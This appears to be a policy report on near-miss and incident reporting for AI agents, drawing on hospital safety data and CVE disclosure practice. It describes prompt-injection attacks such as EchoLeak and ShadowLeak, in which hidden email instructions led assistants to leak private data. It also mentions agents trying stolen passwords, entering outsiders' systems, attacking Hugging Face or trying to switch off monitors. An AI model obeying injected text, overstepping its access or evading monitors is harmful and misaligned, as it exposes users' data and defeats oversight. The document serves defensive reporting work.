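Sometimes only luck prevents harm. If an agent sends money to a closed account, the bank may return it without anyone having caught the mistake. A report should record whether a safeguard, a person or luck prevented the harm, because the same luck may not recur.

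Much of the support for these arguments comes from people who ran reporting systems. The directors Barach and Small interviewed believed their systems were worth the cost, and other experts readily gave examples of dangers that reports had helped to control. Their opinions and examples are weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates with and without near-miss reporting.

### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

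The case for collecting near misses assumes that they have the same causes as accidents. Barach and Small state without qualification that the same patterns of failure come before both and that only recovery determines the outcome. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, which describes a newer hospital reporting programme, still lists shared causes among the foundations of incident reporting.

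A stronger version of the idea adds that harmless accidents and injuries occur in a fixed ratio. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* traces it to H.W. Heinrich, who drew accidents as a pyramid in the 1930s. His best-known figures were 300 harmless accidents and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If that ratio always held, halving the harmless accidents would halve the major injuries.

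The ratios Barach and Small give vary a hundredfold, so a ratio from one activity is no guide to the ratio in another. Reducing the most common near misses may also do nothing about the worst ones. Suppose a company's coding agents try and fail 900 times a day to open a renamed folder, and try three times to use another customer's password. Correcting the folder's name would eliminate nearly all the near misses but would not stop the password attempts, which are the serious danger.

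Blocked actions are also a biased sample, because a filter stops only what somebody designed it to stop. A company that studied only its blocked actions would learn most about the dangers it already guards against. It could miss, for example, an agent with permission to pay suppliers that uses an old account number every week without triggering a block.

Unlike hospitals, developers and deployers can test the assumption by replaying a blocked action in a sealed copy of the system with the block removed. If the agent deletes customers' records in 60 of 100 replays, the near miss deserves as much attention as an accident. If it asks for help every time, the block probably prevented very little.

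### How much harm hospital systems capture

The best measurements of hospital reporting concern actual harm. They are still relevant to near misses, because staff who overlook injuries will probably also overlook many events that could have caused injury but didn't.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. With the trigger tool, trained reviewers search a patient's chart for clues, such as an abnormal test result or an antidote, and then investigate whether treatment harmed the patient. A physician checks their conclusions.

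This method found 354 harmful events. An automated search of the codes hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. According to American Medical News (2011), the voluntary reports included none of the deaths and none of the cases in which a patient needed life-saving treatment.

At one of the hospitals, Classen and colleagues judged each method against the findings of a separate team that reviewed the patients' complete records. They also tested a broader set of codes there.

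| Method | Share of harmed patients found | Share of unharmed patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Broader set of codes | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Standard set of codes | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

Even the full review could miss harm that nobody had written down, so these figures may overstate the share of harm that the trigger tool found. But they are strong evidence against relying on voluntary reports, and they show that an automated search can miss most of the harm. The best method used clues to decide where people should read closely.

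The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found a similar problem in a national sample, described in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Physicians identified 302 harmful events in the medical records of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. When asked whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events, hospitals answered for 293, and the systems had captured 14% of those. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability.

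A later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), followed patients who left hospital in October 2018. It counted events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports, so its results look much better than the earlier study's but are not directly comparable. Hospitals most often flagged the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without staff becoming much more likely to report it.

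| | Patients leaving in October 2008 | Patients leaving in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 | 94 |
| Missed | 253 | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

### What staff did not think they should report

Hospital administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the events in the 2012 study reportable. Some events involved no obvious error, and others were known side effects, happened often or did little lasting harm. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter problems, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a particular moment, while an infection develops over days and may look like part of the illness.

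These explanations came from administrators about two years after the events, so they may not match what the staff were thinking. But the later study produced similar answers. Hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not separate another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

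Near misses are probably even harder to recognise, because no injury draws attention to them. Lee (2021) interviewed nine nurses for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*. Near misses went unreported partly because nurses did not notice them or were confused about how to report them. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are, but the reasons are consistent with the larger studies.

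People who work with agents are likely to develop the same blind spots. Someone who watches an agent retry refused requests all day will soon stop paying attention to refusals. A bookkeeper who rejects a wrong payment and then approves the right one may feel there is nothing left to report.

A list of reportable events would help. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals for the 2012 study, and none of the hospitals had such a list. OIG recommended that federal agencies create one, and in 2025 it was still asking agencies to agree on definitions of harm. But a list can also narrow what people look for, and Barach and Small cite research suggesting that broad definitions help uncover risks nobody has named yet. A scheme can combine specific and broad definitions by listing a dozen events and adding "anything else that worried you".

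### Whether reporting made care safer

A hospital can collect more incident reports without changing how it works, and the changes it does make may not prevent any injuries. The evidence that reporting systems increase the number of reports is stronger than the evidence that they change hospital procedures, and the evidence that they prevent injuries is the weakest.

Hospitals have increased reports of drug reactions, at least for a time, through training and easier forms. Some hospitals also run "good catch" programmes, which recognise staff who report a problem they stopped before it reached a patient. Such a programme can easily produce a measurable rise in reports, but that alone doesn't show whether patients are safer.

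The effect may also depend on the department. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, found that general medicine mainly recorded events with visible outcomes, such as falls and medication errors, and its nurse leaders tended to focus on the individual involved. Obstetrics and neonatology took a team approach and also reported near misses. This suggests that buying reporting software is not enough to get near misses reported, though two divisions are too few to show why they differed.

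There is some evidence that reports change procedures. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, 35 of which looked at the effects of reporting on hospitals and their patients. It found some changes to clinical settings and processes, but little evidence of change in the management decisions that had made errors likely. In the inspector general's 2012 study, 5 of 40 reported events led to a change in policy or practice.

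Evidence that reporting reduced harm to patients is weaker still. Stavropoulou and colleagues found little, and nearly a decade later Sehgal (2024) still called the benefits for learning contentious in *What is the effectiveness of reporting systems in promoting learning in healthcare?* A study could easily miss a real benefit, because serious injuries from any one cause are rare and hospitals change many things at once. But designers of a scheme for AI agents cannot assume that collecting near misses will reduce harm just because hospitals do it.

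A likely reason for the weak results is that hospitals put more effort into collecting reports than into acting on them. England's national system received 612,414 reports in six months, or more than 3,000 a day. About 1% involved severe harm or death and another 6% moderate harm. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that completing the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time health service employees. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) describes both local and national systems as overwhelmed, and suggests focusing on what each provider can learn locally.

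Airlines had investigators and a long habit of acting on their findings before they had large databases of incident reports, and hospitals copied the databases more readily than the use of investigators. If a patient receives somebody else's medicine, the report can be short and imperfectly classified, but someone has to go to the ward and find out how it happened. People designing a new reporting scheme for AI agents should therefore decide how many near misses they can investigate before they decide how many to request.

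### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

Barach and Small hope that near misses will keep people from "forgetting to be afraid". Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that near misses can have the opposite effect.

In one experiment, people judged a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had survived a fault only by luck. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, although the manager's decisions were identical. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take the same risk again.

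In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more precautions when an account of a near miss stressed how close the disaster had come. "The agent tried to send €4,200 to a stranger, and a single filter stopped it" is more likely to prompt someone to investigate than "The filter blocked the payment", which describes the same event but sounds reassuring.

OpenAI's early alerts may be a real-world example. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after responders dealt with the 5 July alert. Containing the problem may have made it seem less serious, although OpenAI's account does not show whether anyone thought this.

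Reviewers could guard against this bias by rating how much harm the agent's attempted action could have caused before they learn whether it succeeded or what stopped it. A company could test the method by giving the same cases to two groups of reviewers, telling only one group the outcome, and comparing their ratings.

### What automatic records solve

A hospital near miss often leaves no record unless somebody reports it. An agent's scaffolding can record every blocked tool call, refused permission and payment that a person rejects. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI providers using several layers of automated monitoring, from filters that act immediately to slower checks of stored logs. This automation removes much of the problem of getting people to report, but somebody still has to recognise which records matter and act on them.

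Many blocked actions are not near misses. The filter may have stopped a legitimate payment, or the bookkeeper may have rejected a correct one because the firm was short of cash. When a person rejects an action, the software should ask for a reason, with choices such as "wrong recipient", "wrong amount", "I changed my mind" and "I didn't understand it". Answering takes one click and gives the deployer information they can't get from the log.

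A version of the trigger tool could help reviewers find events that no filter blocked. An antidote in a patient's chart is a sign that somebody had to correct something. In an agent's records, similar signs would include a refund, a restored backup, a cancelled password or a user who stops a task halfway through. A reviewer following up these signs might find the payment that everyone approved even though it went to an old account number.

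Automating this search would save time, but *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* notes that existing hospital tools for finding harm have limited ability and that none is broadly accepted. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* points out that one method may miss an event that another finds. A deployer should therefore keep several sources, including ordinary complaints.

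### Choosing 50 records out of 1,000

Suppose the company with the renamed folder records 1,000 blocked actions a day, and its safety team has time to read 50. The 1,000 consist of the 900 failed attempts to open the folder, the three attempts to use another customer's password, and 97 minor actions.

If the team picks 50 records at random, each of the three grave actions has a 95% chance of going unread. The chance of missing all three is about 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, so the team has a 14% chance of reading at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to read about 630 records a day.

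If the team read actions at random for 30 such days, it would almost certainly read at least one grave action. But a month is a long time to let an agent keep trying other people's passwords, and the team would have read only four or five of the 90 grave actions by then.

Grouping identical records raises the team's chance of seeing at least one grave action from 14% to 87%, because the team can read one record to represent the 900 folder errors and use its other 49 readings on the remaining 100 actions. The groups have to be narrow, though. If the software put every refused request for access into one group, the password attempts would be hidden among the folder errors.

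Even with grouping, the team would read all three grave actions on only about one day in nine. It therefore has to sort by severity as well. The score should reflect the harm that could have followed if the block had failed:

- what the action could have reached, such as another customer's data or a bank account
- whether anyone could have reversed it
- how many other safeguards remained
- whether the agent looked for another route after the refusal

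The team could read the 40 records with the highest scores and another 10 chosen at random from the rest. Suppose that, without any grouping, the scoring puts each grave action in the top 40 four times out of five. If its errors are independent, the team will read at least one of the three on 99% of days and all three on about half. But if all three attempts use the same unfamiliar trick, the scoring may miss them all.

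The ten random records can reveal that the scoring is failing badly, but they cannot show that the unread records are safe. If the team reads 300 random records in a month and finds nothing grave, the true share of grave actions could still be as high as 1%. That would be nearly ten grave actions a day among the 960 that the scoring placed lower.

If more than 50 actions a day look grave, the company needs more reviewers, or it needs to restrict the agent until there are fewer such actions. The team should not simply raise the threshold until the number fits its working hours.

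### Which near misses should leave the company

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. The warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack support the case for independent investigations, because an outside body might have questioned the decision to carry on.

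But reporting every near miss externally would repeat the hospitals' mistake on a larger scale. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes World Health Organization guidelines, which warn that asking for reports of all errors could produce an overwhelming number. One company in the example above would file 365,000 reports a year.

Companies should report a near miss to the outside body if it could have caused serious harm and only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented that harm. They should also report any near miss in which the agent entered an outsider's system, tried to disable or deceive a monitor, or repeated dangerous behaviour after the company thought it had fixed the cause. These tests are more specific than the US agencies' "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk", so they leave less to each company's judgement.

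| Near miss | Where it should go |
|---|---|
| An agent asks for a folder it may not open, and stops when refused | Internal count |
| A bookkeeper rejects one payment to a wrong account | Internal review |
| Bookkeepers at many firms reject payments with the same error | Outside body, because other firms may not have noticed |
| An agent's payment bounces only because the account was closed | Internal review; outside body if the sum was large or the cause could affect others |
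| An agent uses a stolen password and the last check stops it | Outside body |
| An agent enters another organisation's system but does no damage | Outside body and that organisation |
| An agent tries to switch off its monitor | Outside body |

A duty to report does not guarantee reports, even of events that a company has already found. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked at the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the later study. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events to an outside body, but hospitals reported only 5 of the 15. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria, and others could not tell whether anyone had reported the event.

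Deployers could avoid some of these failures by building the criteria into their software. An attempt to use a stolen password could automatically open a draft report, which a named employee would have to send or record a reason for not sending. The outside body could then inspect a sample of the decisions not to report, and some of the records the company had kept for internal review.

### What people who report are owed

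Barach and Small list rapid, meaningful feedback as one feature of successful reporting systems. In the general medicine division described earlier, reporters rarely received feedback outside staff meetings. Someone who reports a near miss has even less reason to keep reporting than someone who reports an injury, because the immediate problem has already gone away.

The bookkeeper should get a receipt at once, with a reference number and a way to add information. Within a couple of weeks, the deployer or receiving body should say whether anyone will investigate and, if not, why. When the work ends, it should explain what changed. "You rejected a payment in June, and the approval screen now shows when an account number is new" is much better feedback than a general thank-you.

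Telling people that their report led to no change, and why, is also useful. In the 2012 study, hospitals did not investigate 12 of the 40 reported events because they thought the events were isolated. If a deployer gave the bookkeeper that explanation, the bookkeeper could reply that the same thing had happened twice since.

Nobody can write a personal reply to each of 1,000 automatic records, so feedback on those should go to the people who run the agent and maintain its safeguards, as a short account of what the reviewers found and who has to fix it. The receiving body can also publish anonymous accounts for everyone else, as aviation's reporting system does in its newsletter, *Callback*. If an account would help an attacker get past a filter, the body should withhold the details until deployers have had time to repair the filter.

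## Telling everyone who shares a flaw: lessons from CVE coordination

Many deployers can share a single flaw. If one of them discovers that its agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices, the others need to know before an attacker finds out. Software security teams have handled this problem for decades, using CVE identifiers to make sure everyone is talking about the same flaw. Their system works best for a patchable defect in a numbered version of a program, and flaws in agents often don't fit that description. Serious flaws of any kind have also become hard to keep secret, as the leak of two flaws in the programming language PHP showed in October 2026.

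### From private report to public record

Suppose a researcher finds that a payment tool lets one customer read another's invoices. The usual process is:

1. The researcher privately tells the supplier, the organisation that makes or maintains the tool.
2. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers, gives the flaw a number.
3. The people who know about the flaw agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep it secret.
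4. The supplier writes and tests a patch, and may share it early with companies that distribute the software.
5. On the agreed day, the supplier publishes the patch and an explanation, and the numbering authority publishes the CVE record.
6. Other organisations add a severity score from 0 to 10 and say whether attackers are using the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a well-known list of exploited flaws, which federal agencies must fix by a deadline.

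The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set deadlines for the CVE record, which an authority must publish within 72 hours of making its identifier public. The rules do not require an embargo or set the length of one.

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, covers the whole disclosure process, including embargoes, and explains when a neutral coordinator can help. The center normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Without such a deadline, a supplier could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

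An embargo leaves everyone outside it exposed to the flaw and unaware of it. This is reasonable while attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves, but becomes harder to defend as flaws get easier to find.

### Who decides when suppliers disagree

Many numbering authorities are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. The rules give the authority closest to the product, usually its supplier, the first chance to assign an identifier, but that supplier may prefer to deny that the flaw exists.

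If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to number it or stays silent for 72 hours, the decision passes to a "Root", an organisation that oversees a group of numbering authorities. If the Root decides the flaw is a real vulnerability, it must get another authority to number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret and the supplier denies it, the researcher must use the programme's dispute process. A published record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. When two authorities both claim a flaw, the lowest body that oversees both of them decides.

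The rules also determine how many identifiers a shared flaw gets. If 40 agents use the same faulty library to read email, the flaw gets one identifier because the agents share the code. If five of the agents instead make the same mistake in following a standard that the others follow safely, each of the five gets its own identifier. If nobody could follow the standard safely, the flaw in the standard gets one identifier.

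These procedures settle what to call a flaw, but they don't give anyone the power to make a supplier write a patch or keep an embargo. A coordinator works mainly by persuasion. For cases that involve many suppliers, guidance from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends using a coordinator where appropriate and being ready to respond quickly if the news gets out early.

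### What the EchoLeak identifier settled

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions, collect confidential data and send the data to the attacker in a request. The employee did not have to click on anything.

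Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not need to act because Microsoft had fixed the service on its own servers (TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the company's statement). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

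The identifier gave everyone a common name for the flaw and showed that Microsoft accepted it was real, but Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still rated its severity differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Both said an attacker could exploit it over a network without a login or any help from the user.

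The record also leaves out much that an investigator would want. In the copy held by GCVE, a public vulnerability database, the field for the affected version contains only a dash (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*). Microsoft describes the problem in one sentence as "AI command injection", without explaining why the model complied.

The identifier also would not have led anyone to closely related flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. That version required the user to click, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs itself warned that the technique might work on other agents (Ravia (2025), *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability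 Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

One such case, ShadowLeak, followed within weeks. Researchers reported it to OpenAI in June 2025. The attack used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own browser and security logs might have shown nothing. To find out whether it had lost data, a customer would have had to ask OpenAI.

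### A flaw in a tool that many agents use

The CVE system worked better for CVE-2025-53110, which the security company Cymulate disclosed in July 2025. The flaw was in a free tool server that lets agents read and write files in folders the user has chosen. The server checked only whether a requested path began with the name of an allowed folder, so an agent with permission to open a folder called "invoices" could open a neighbouring one called "invoices-private".

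| Question | EchoLeak | File server flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions are affected? | A dash | Those before 2025.7.1, or before 0.6.3 under the older numbering |
| Who has to act? | Microsoft | Everyone running an old version |
| Why did it work? | Partly unknown, because nobody outside Microsoft has explained the model's decision | The server compared folder names badly |
| Which other products are at risk? | Other agents that read untrusted text and private data | Any agent that includes the server |

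A deployer that knows its agent uses the file server can look up the version and learn within minutes whether it has the flaw. But if another company built the agent, the deployer may not know that it includes the server. An agent with the faulty server may also still be safe, for instance because it runs on a computer with no private folders.

The CVE Program is piloting a way for suppliers to add information to CVE records about how a flaw in a component affects their own products (*CVE Announce*, 2026). An agent's deployer could use the same approach to tell customers "we include this server, but our agent can't reach the vulnerable part".

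### Where agents don't fit

Some agent flaws have CVE numbers. Pustozerova and colleagues list several besides EchoLeak, including one in Copilot Studio and one in GitHub Copilot. But many agent weaknesses fall partly or wholly outside the CVE system.

Some behaviours can't be completely removed by a patch. Suppose a model obeys hidden instructions in 8 of 100 tests, and retraining reduces that to 1. The developer could call the flaw fixed, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails would still expect about ten successes. The record should therefore give the success rate, the test and the date. The CVE rules also advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. A filter for hidden instructions is such a technique, so a supplier could argue that a way around it should not get a CVE number.

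Hosted models can change without a new version number, so a deployer that reads about a flaw in September may be unable to tell whether its agent had the flaw in June. The developer should give every change a dated build number and let deployers look up which build handled a particular task. It should also disclose each flaw after fixing it, even if deployers have nothing to install, because they may need to search their old records for harm.

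Parts that each work as intended can be dangerous in combination. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An email reader, a customer database and a web browser can each be sound, yet an agent with all three may leak the database. If the user chose that combination, no single supplier is clearly responsible for the flaw. Under the CVE rules, commonly understood changes to settings by an authorised user also shouldn't count as vulnerabilities. A scheme for agents should let a flaw record describe a combination, so that deployers can check for it.

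The rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Other developers could have learned from weaknesses in that test environment, but those weaknesses would not normally qualify for a CVE number.

Finally, an incident may involve no flaw of the kind CVE covers. A CVE vulnerability can be exploited, but nobody exploited Anthropic's model when it filed the visa applications. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects the AI system from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. A model's tendency to continue its task on a real website when a practice page fails to load is a lasting weakness that other developers should hear about, but misreading one ambiguous instruction may not be.

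### Proposals for AI flaws

The CVE Program's position is that AI deserves no special treatment. Its rules forbid numbering authorities from assigning or refusing an identifier solely because of the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. On the podcast We Speak CVE, members of the programme's board have described assignment as technology neutral. A supplier therefore cannot dismiss a flaw just because it involves a model, but the flaw still has to affect security to qualify for an identifier.

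*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes extending disclosure beyond security. Developers would publish fuller descriptions of what a model is for, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported problem is a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may concern. Longpre and colleagues stress that one attack can often work on several companies' models.

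Cattell and colleagues mainly deal with who decides what counts as a flaw, which matters most when a developer insists that its model is behaving as designed. Longpre and colleagues offer more help with reaching other deployers. For agents, reaching deployers is more urgent, since a warning can be useful even while people argue about whether the problem is a flaw. Similarly, the CVE Program tells authorities that cannot reach a clear decision to err on the side of assigning a CVE number.

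A scheme for agents should keep CVE numbers where they already work, and include them in a wider list of flaws. If the file server's flaw had a CVE number and a separate AI flaw number with no link between them, some deployers would search for one and miss the other.

### Linking incidents, flaws and components

An incident can involve several flaws, a flaw can contribute to many incidents, and a component can appear in hundreds of agents. The receiving body should therefore give incidents, flaws and components separate identifiers and record the links between them.

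Suppose the accounting agent reads invoices through a mail tool made by another company. A travel company's agent uses the same tool. Investigators find two flaws:

- FLAW-1: the mail tool removes the warning that a sender's address may be forged.
- FLAW-2: the accounting agent does not compare an account number with the supplier's confirmed details before paying.

The receiving body has four incidents on file.

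| Incident | What happened | Components | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| INC-1 | A building firm pays a fraudster who sent a forged invoice | Accounting agent 4.2, mail tool 1.8 | FLAW-1, FLAW-2 |
| INC-2 | A dental practice pays a supplier's old account | Accounting agent 4.2 | FLAW-2 |
| INC-3 | A travel agency sends passport scans to a stranger who forged a client's address | Travel agent 2.0, mail tool 1.8 | FLAW-1 |
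| INC-4 | A bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the wrong supplier | Accounting agent 4.2 | None |

The links show that the travel company and the accounting-software company both need a warning about FLAW-1, though they may never have heard of each other. So does every other deployer of mail tool 1.8, including those with no incidents so far. The links also show that a new version of the mail tool might have prevented INC-1 and INC-3, but that the dental practice's money would still have gone to the old account.

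Totals should count each incident only once. The two flaws have two incidents each, but only three incidents are involved, because INC-1 is linked to both flaws. Each link between an incident and a flaw also needs its own confidence grade, since investigators may be sure that the mail tool has FLAW-1 but much less sure that the flaw mattered in INC-3.

Each link between a flaw and a component should be marked "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown", as in CVE records. If a calendar tool shares some of the mail tool's code but nobody has tested it, its deployers should get a warning marked "unknown", which gives them a reason to test it. If investigators later find that FLAW-1 is two separate problems, the receiving body should split the record and keep the old number as a pointer to the new ones.

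The links between incident records and a flaw can be more sensitive than the records themselves. If the public could see that INC-1 and INC-3 both involved the mail tool, an attacker would know to look for a flaw there. The receiving body should therefore hide these links until deployers have had time to fix the flaw, even if short descriptions of the incidents are already public.

### Money, backlogs and a flood of reports

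A widely used system can depend on very few organisations. In April 2025, the nonprofit MITRE, which runs the CVE Program under contract to the US government, warned that the program's funding would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

The programme was still growing in 2026. In May, Luxembourg's incident response centre announced that it would become a numbering authority under ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (CIRCL, 2026). Having more authorities made the programme less dependent on any one of them for new numbers, but it still relied on MITRE as its secretariat, one of its top-level Roots and an authority of last resort. A scheme for agents should have more than one funder, and another organisation should hold a working copy of its records.

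The NVD, which the US standards institute NIST runs, adds severity scores and product details to CVE records. In early 2024 it fell behind, leaving thousands of records without this information. One response has been to get the numbering authorities to supply more of it, and in May 2026 the CVE Program recognised 261 of them for doing so. This spreads the work, but many of these authorities are suppliers scoring flaws in their own products. A second score can differ considerably from the supplier's, as it did for EchoLeak, although in that case the supplier's was higher.

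AI has increased the number of reports that people have to check. The PHP security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October 2026 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). AI helps the team group and test reports, but a person makes every decision. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors.

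A body that collects agent flaws should expect the same flood of reports. It could ask for a test that anyone can run, and give priority to reports that include one. But it shouldn't reject the rest, because a bookkeeper who notices something odd may not be able to write a test.

### The PHP leak

About 70% of websites run PHP. In 2024, a developer working on another problem noticed that PHP could corrupt its memory when a request used too much. Nobody could find a way to exploit this, and every possible fix had serious drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay a "structural failure".

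On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. Three organisations found it within two weeks, so an attacker might have found it too.

Daubois (2026) reports in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the final fix changed 390 files. By October, nearly 100 vendors were preparing for a coordinated release on the 22nd that would fix this flaw and a related one.

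News of the flaws leaked on 20 October. An anonymous forum user posted about them and later said they had not known about the restrictions (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Another security firm, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

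At 07:41 that morning, Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, released builds containing the fix. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the foundation's board replied that they had seen only people probing for a way in. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, gives both accounts and sides with the foundation.

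InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. This does not show that Lorenc was right, because the attempt may not have succeeded. In its public notice, PHP had reserved the right to release early if there was "evidence of active exploitation" (Redmond (2026), *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*), a phrase that could include failed attempts or only successful attacks.

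Lorenc's better argument was that Chainguard had found the same issue on 16 October by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The company had just heard that something was coming in PHP, so the discovery was not completely independent. But if a hint and a simple prompt are enough to find a vulnerability, a long embargo mostly keeps it secret from defenders. That supports shorter embargoes for everyone more than one company ending an embargo six hours early.

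Organisations took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for the October problem (Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome doesn't settle that question, because the rush to patch may have prevented the attacks.

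Everyone in an embargo on an agent flaw should agree beforehand on who can end it and what evidence is enough to do so. For example, they could decide that one confirmed break-in ends the embargo at once, while failed attempts lead to a call within the hour. They should also set a date for reconsidering the embargo if a second person independently finds the flaw.

The coordinator should have safe temporary advice ready from the first day. During the PHP leak, the most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that mattered for the other flaw but not the main one. Daubois found that none of the articles he read gave the official first recommendation for the main flaw. Linking each piece of advice to the identifier of the flaw it addresses would make this mistake easier to spot.

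Agents have an advantage here because a deployer can often reduce the danger without revealing the flaw. For example, the coordinator could advise the accounting agent's customers to have a person approve every payment to a new account. This would protect them while the mail tool's supplier writes a patch, and an attacker would learn very little from it. The approvals would take customers some time, so the coordinator should say when it expects they can stop.

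Deployers also need to know what their agents contain. InfoQ reports that website operators spent the day of the PHP release working out whether they used PHP and where to get the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched. A company that hosts an agent can update every customer at once, but someone who downloaded an open-weight model and a few tools last year may not be on any notification list.

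## Who files, by when, and with what legal protection

When several companies share responsibility for an agent, each may expect another to report what the agent did. In the invoice case, the accounting-software company could leave the report to the payment service, which has no reason to think anything went wrong. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed managing AI incidents at a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the workshop's report (IR 8621), still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

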